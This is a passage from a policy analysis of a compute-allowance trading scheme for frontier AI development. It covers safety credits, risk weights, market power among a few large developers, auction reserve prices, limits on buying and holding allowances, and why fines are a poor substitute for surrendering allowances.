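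Arbel's stronger argument is that companies may spend very little on safety now. He says OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but the team got only 1% to 2%. When so little goes to safety, even a badly targeted incentive might help. Arbel compares such an incentive to the American tax credit for research on rare diseases, which shifted the spending of drug companies that already had plenty of money. In the following decades, regulators approved hundreds of new drugs for rare diseases. But safety research has no test of success as clear as drug approval.

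Arbel also recommends public awards and safety leaderboards, because he thinks companies can't fake prestige. Awards based on other researchers' judgment might be hard to game. A leaderboard would be easier to game if its tests track general capability, as he says many safety benchmarks do.

Some real safety work also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, was meant to make models follow people's wishes, but it also made them much more useful as products. Gan shows that this problem remains even when an auditor correctly identifies how much compute goes to safety research. If the work behind a credit prevents $4m of harm but speeds up dangerous capabilities enough to cause another $2m, the credit is worth only $2m, and a $3m floor would be too high.

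The authority could reduce these errors by paying part of the price later. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that a developer could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. The authority could similarly pay half the price of a credit on approval and half when an independent team has reproduced the result. This would work for a new safeguard that others can test, but the authority would learn much less about work against rare catastrophes, since several years without one are likely whether or not the work was any good.

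Better auditing may come from an agreement that six AI and chip companies made with the White House in September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan observes that the agreement doesn't set aside any compute for safety research. To support a credit scheme, auditors would also need to check how companies divide their compute and whether their safety work advances capabilities. Ideally, they would estimate how much each kind of safety work reduces the danger, which is what a credit is supposed to represent.

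### Credits or risk weights

Christoph's risk weights reward safety without creating a second market. In the earlier example, lowering the weight on a run from 1 to 0.9 saved a developer ten allowances. With a price floor of $5m per allowance, those ten are worth $50m even in a low-demand year. The authority doesn't have to buy anything, but it may sell ten fewer allowances and lose $50m of revenue.

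Christoph argues that imperfect pricing is still better than no pricing, but mistakes have different consequences under the two systems. A worthless credit wastes the $3m somebody pays for it. Wrongly reducing a risk weight to 0.9 frees ten allowances, which other developers will use in a high-demand year. If each unit of compute does $5m of harm, the mistake causes another $50m. Credits avoid this as long as they don't let anyone use more compute.

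Safety credits can also pay for work that risk weights don't reward. A university has no large training runs, so a lower risk weight wouldn't help it, but it could find a flaw that affects every company's models, earn credits for the finding, and sell them to developers. Risk weights are better suited to safeguards on a particular model, which evaluators can test directly.

For research that benefits everyone, the authority may not need tradable credits. Van Humbeeck and colleagues recommended that Flanders abolish the obligation and the certificate market, and instead pay guaranteed prices that differ by technology. An AI authority could likewise choose the safety research it wants and pay for it from a fixed budget, perhaps funded by allowance auctions. It would lose the market's ability to find the cheapest producer, but a market for safety work might favor producers who are good at paperwork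 over those who do good research.

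## Guarding against market power among a few developers

Most of the calculations so far assume that a developer can buy or sell as many allowances as it likes without moving the price. This is roughly true in a market with hundreds of power stations. But at the frontier of AI, one company's decision to buy 20 more allowances could change the price for everyone, and the company would know it. Bornstein and Bedi call the market for state-of-the-art AI an oligopoly, yet their theorem assumes that every company trades at a set price.

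With few participants, there may be hardly any trade. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, describes a market in water pollution rights on Wisconsin's Fox River in the early 1980s. The gains from trading seemed large, but researchers have documented only one trade, between a wastewater plant and a paper mill.

### How few developers there are

The number of participants depends on the size threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 models from 12 developers, up to mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, which is one allowance in the running example. Only two of the estimates are above 10^26 FLOP, although several models on the list have no estimate. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP has probably grown since. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, expected tens of models to pass that threshold within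 months.

A low threshold would therefore bring in more developers, but a few would still do most of the buying. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. The margins of error are wide, but OpenAI and DeepMind together probably had about half of the five developers' capacity. At the chip speed that the draft international agreement assumes, even SpaceXAI could use up all 120 allowances in about three weeks.

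Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's suppliers include Google and xAI, which also compete with it. If the scheme required chip owners to hold the allowances, Anthropic would depend on its competitors for allowances as well as chips. The authority can avoid this by requiring allowances from the developer that runs the job.

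### A developer large enough to move the price

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) models a market with one large firm and many small, price-taking ones. To apply this to compute, suppose demand is high and one leading developer accounts for half of it. The *q*th unit is worth 20 − 0.2*q* million dollars to the leader, and the smaller developers together have the same demand. In a competitive market, each side would use 60 units and an allowance would cost $8m.

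Let *G* be the number of free allowances the leader receives, *q* the number it uses and *p* the price. The smaller developers receive the rest. Each allowance that the leader sells them lowers the price by *s*, which is $0.2m here, and the leader takes that loss on everything it sells. It therefore stops selling when the value of its own last unit, *v*(*q*), is

*v*(*q*) = *p* − *s*(*G* − *q*).

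If it is a buyer, *G* − *q* is negative, and it stops buying while its last unit is still worth more than the price. In this example the solution is *q* = 40 + *G*/3.

| Leader's free allowances | Leader's use | Smaller developers' use | Allowance price | Value of leader's last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | $4m | $12m |
| 30 | 50 | 70 | $6m | $10m |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | $8m | $8m |
| 90 | 70 | 50 | $10m | $6m |
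| 120 | 80 | 40 | $12m | $4m |

Developers use 120 units in total in every row, but compute is divided efficiently only in the middle row, where the leader receives what it would use in a competitive market. The divisions in the top and bottom rows each waste $80m of value. In the earlier analysis, a developer's free allocation affected its wealth but not its compute use, whereas the allocation affects both when the developer has market power.

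A regulator that knew every developer's demand could avoid the problem by giving the leader 60 allowances. Montero doubts that any regulator knows this much, or that politics would let it keep adjusting the allocation.

Market power can also reduce total compute. If the leader owns all 120 allowances in a low-demand year, it profits most by selling 35 for $7m each, using 70 and leaving 15 idle. Total use falls to 105 units, as it might under a price floor, but the smaller developers get only a third of the compute.

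Governments can act like large traders too. Montero points out that a country can push up an international permit price by taxing permit exports, even if each of its firms is small. Countries that share a compute cap would need to rule this out in their agreement.

### Buying allowances to keep them from rivals

In Hahn's model, the leader cares only about what it pays or earns for permits. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) adds that a firm may also hold permits to raise its rivals' costs and win their customers. Montero explains that this motive leads a large firm to sell fewer permits, or buy more, than Hahn's model predicts.

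Suppose each allowance the leader keeps from smaller developers brings it an extra $3m of business. If it starts with 60 allowances in the high-demand year, it buys five more and the price rises to $9m. If it starts with 30, the extra business partly offsets its incentive to hold back to keep the price low, so it buys 25 allowances instead of 20, which is closer to the efficient 30.

If keeping an allowance from rivals is worth $10m to the leader, it will buy even allowances it can't use. In a low-demand year, it starts with 60, buys 20 more for $6m each and leaves ten unused. The smaller developers then have 40.

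Hahn's result applies to any developer that is large compared with the allowance market, even if it has no competitors for its products. Exclusion requires rivals that want the same customers and can't easily make do with less compute. A shortage of allowances limits how many customers a rival can serve if the scheme covers inference, and delays the rival's next model if it covers training. A developer might not need many allowances to block a rival's large training run. If the run needs 100 of 120 allowances in total, anyone who holds 21 can block it.

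Montero doubts that exclusion would show up in trading data. In his numerical example, a large firm with market power in both permits and products trades exactly as many permits as it would if it had no power over product prices. It cuts production to raise the product price, so it needs fewer permits, and this offsets its wish to keep permits from rivals. An authority therefore can't conclude from normal-looking trades that no firm is hoarding permits.

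Evidence from existing markets is mixed. In the American sulphur dioxide market, four firms received 43% of the permits for 1995 to 1999. Two studies that Montero reviews found no sign that the firms used this position to manipulate the market, though neither compared prices with the cost of cutting emissions. In southern California's nitrogen oxide market, Kolstad and Wolak found that electricity generators used high permit prices in 2000 and 2001 to justify higher bids for their electricity. The generators didn't need a large share of the permits to do this, but the tactic depended on few trades, widely varying permit prices and their expectation that they would have to justify their bids to a regulator. Montero therefore considers the case very specific to California. A compute market with five large developers could easily have few trades too, but the tactic would help the developers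 only if a regulator oversaw what they charged their customers.

### How a reserve price limits underbidding

Selling the allowances at auction avoids the problem of who gets free ones, but it gives every developer an interest in a low price. Suppose two equal developers bid for 120 allowances in a low-demand year. All winners pay the highest losing bid, or the reserve price if no bid loses. The earlier examples used the lowest winning bid, but the difference is small when there are many bidders. If both developers bid what allowances are worth to them, each wins 60 at $2m apiece and the authority raises $240m.

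Each developer could instead bid $14m apiece for 60 allowances and ask for no more. All the bids then win, and if there is no reserve price, both developers pay nothing. Neither can gain by asking for more. If one bids less than $14m for a 61st allowance, the bid loses but raises the price of the 60 it has won. To win the 61st, it would have to bid more than $14m and pay $14m for each of the 61.

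The developers can reach this outcome without a secret agreement, so a ban on collusion may not prevent it. According to Montero, Robert Wilson showed in 1979 that single-price auctions can end far below the competitive price even with many bidders. Honest bidding is also possible, and we can't tell from the theory which outcome to expect. The table shows what happens if both developers hold back in this way.

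| Reserve price | Revenue, low demand | Units used, low demand | Revenue, high demand | Units used, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 120 | $0 | 120 |
| $1m | $120m | 120 | $120m | 120 |
| $2m | $240m | 120 | $240m | 120 |
| $5m | $450m | 90 | $600m | 120 |

A $1m reserve price is below the competitive price even when demand is low, yet it raises $120m without changing how much anyone computes. The $5m floor, which has no effect on honest bidders in a high-demand year, is now worth $600m to the authority. Wood and Jotzo likewise note that a reserve price can protect the seller independently of its role as a floor.

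A leader that faces many small bidders can also stay out of the auction and buy from the winners afterwards. In the high-demand year, it then buys 40 allowances at $4m, as in the first row of the earlier table, instead of 60 at $8m, and its net gain rises from $360m to $480m. If the authority promises to buy back any allowance for $5m, smaller developers won't sell to the leader for less. The leader then buys 45 at $5m, and the value lost because compute is poorly divided falls from $80m to $45m. The authority doesn't have to buy any allowances.

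Montero has proposed a more thorough remedy, in which the authority refunds part of each bidder's payment so that a developer pays only for the value its purchases take away from the others. With two equal developers and high demand, the other developer's computing would be worth $1,000m if it had all the allowances and is worth $840m when it has 60. Each developer therefore pays $160m after getting back $320m of the $480m it first paid. Honest bidding is then each developer's best choice, whatever the other does. However, the authority keeps only $320m of the $960m, and if all the bidders form a cartel they can still get the allowances for nothing. A reserve price is simpler and guarantees some revenue.

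### How a floor can make hoarding easier

A binding floor leaves fewer allowances in circulation, so a hoarder has fewer to buy. In a low-demand year with a $5m reserve price, the leader buys 45 allowances at the auction and the smaller developers together buy another 45. Suppose the smaller developers can't keep up with the leader if they have only 40. The 40th is worth $6m to them, so the leader can reduce them to that level by buying five for $30m. Without a floor, they would have started with 60, and the leader would have needed to buy 20 for $120m.

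Hoarding like this works only after the auction closes. While the auction is open, anyone can buy the other 30 allowances for $5m each, so smaller developers can replace any that the leader takes. Offering unsold allowances again at each quarterly auction therefore also protects against hoarding. The leader would have to buy those 30 for $150m as well as the five for $30m, or $180m in total. After the year's last auction, the only protection left is the allowances the authority has put in its reserve. If the authority enforces the floor by buying back and cancelling allowances, it has no allowances to offer.

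### Limits on buying and holding

A purchase limit caps the share of an auction that one developer may buy. It stops a leading developer from buying everything, but a tight limit makes underbidding easier. If five developers may each buy at most 20% of the 120 allowances, their combined bids can't exceed the supply. None has to outbid another, so the price falls to the reserve price. The limit should exceed 30 allowances each, so that any four of the five could buy the whole supply. With only two developers, a limit this loose would let either one buy everything, so the authority has to rely on the reserve price.

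The limit should apply to a whole corporate group and to anyone who buys on its behalf. Otherwise, a developer could ask a cloud provider or an investor to bid for it.

A purchase limit doesn't cover later trades, so the authority also needs a holding limit, which restricts how many allowances a developer may own at once. A limit of 70 would have stopped the leader from holding 80 and leaving ten idle. But it would prevent a training run that needs 100. The authority could exempt allowances that a developer commits irrevocably to a declared run and can no longer sell. If the developer cancels the run, the authority should take them back and auction them.

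Tight holding limits reduced saving and made prices more variable in the laboratory study of California's carbon market rules described earlier. If compute allowances expire quickly, developers will have less reason to save them, so the same limits may do less damage in a compute scheme.

Expiry dates prevent a leading developer from stockpiling allowances over several years, but it could still buy this year's allowances and let them lapse. The authority could therefore require developers to offer unused allowances for sale some months before they expire. In southern California, permits came in two overlapping cycles with different expiry dates. Montero describes a study by Holland and Moore, which found that firms used the overlap to shift permits between periods, but that some facilities held more permits than would be expected in a competitive market. Montero suspects market power may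 be part of the reason, though he calls this speculation.

Long-lived permits affect large buyers and large sellers differently. In a simulation by Liski and Montero, a firm that owned the entire initial stock raised the first price by 55% and total costs by 28%. A firm that started with no stock and had to buy could lower the first price by only about 4%, because sellers preferred to wait for a better one. Short expiry dates therefore weaken a dominant seller, but they also take away small sellers' ability to wait for a better price from a dominant buyer. This makes short expiry dates better suited to a scheme that gives the leading developer many free allowances than to one that requires it to buy them.

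Disclosure helps an authority enforce all these limits. Researchers used public records to follow the four largest firms in the sulphur market and found that, by the end of 2000, American Electric Power had sold about 1.1 million current permits and Southern Company about 1.5 million. Both were large buyers over the longer term, and Liski and Montero argue that a firm trying to keep the price down would not have sold.

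For compute, the authority should see every account and trade as they happen, but publish only total holdings immediately and wait until the year ends to publish individual ones. Publishing individual holdings sooner would show rivals how large a training run a company was planning, and publishing bids would let two developers check that each was asking for only 60 allowances.

### Why paying a fine must not replace surrendering allowances

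Bornstein and Bedi would harshly penalise and tax a company that exceeds its allowances, but they don't give an amount or say whether the company must make up the shortfall. Suppose the authority fines companies $6m for each missing allowance and doesn't make them cover the shortfall. As with safety credits, nobody will then pay more than the fine for an allowance. In a high-demand year, developers want 140 units at $6m each, so they use all 120 allowances and pay fines on another 20 units. The fine acts as a price ceiling with no limit on quantity. In the breakthrough year described earlier, they would use 240 units, twice the cap.

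The total fine in that year would be $720m. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50bn on compute in 2026, so it could pay the fine with less than 2% of that budget. A university or a start-up could not afford it, so a fixed fine lets the richest developers exceed the cap while everyone else has to stay within it.

A fine per violation can be even weaker. Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies* reports that California's SB 53, a law on transparency and incident reporting, sets fines of up to $1m per violation. If a compute scheme copied that maximum and counted a training run as one violation, a developer could pay $1m instead of buying $800m of allowances for a 100-unit run.

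The usual correction is to make developers surrender the missing allowances as well as pay the fine. If the allowances come from next year's supply, each extra unit costs the $6m fine plus next year's allowance price, which averages $5m. This prevents overuse in an ordinary high-demand year, when the 121st unit is worth less than $8m. In the breakthrough year, developers would still exceed the cap by 35 units and use 35 fewer the next year. The two-year total would stay at 240 units, but first-year use would reach 155, so the requirement would not prevent a catastrophe if the 126th unit caused one.

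For a safety cap, the authority has to check for allowances before the computation happens. A data centre could refuse to start a covered run until the developer has deposited enough allowances for it, and stop the run when they are used up. A developer that evades this check should temporarily lose its permission to train, because even a company that can afford any fine can't recover lost time.

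A strict rule of this kind also removes the price ceiling that a fine creates, so a hoarder can charge a desperate rival more than $6m. The allowance reserve described earlier can partly replace that ceiling if the authority sells from it only to developers that need allowances for a declared run. A hoarder then cannot charge more than the reserve's price of $6.8m until the reserve runs out.
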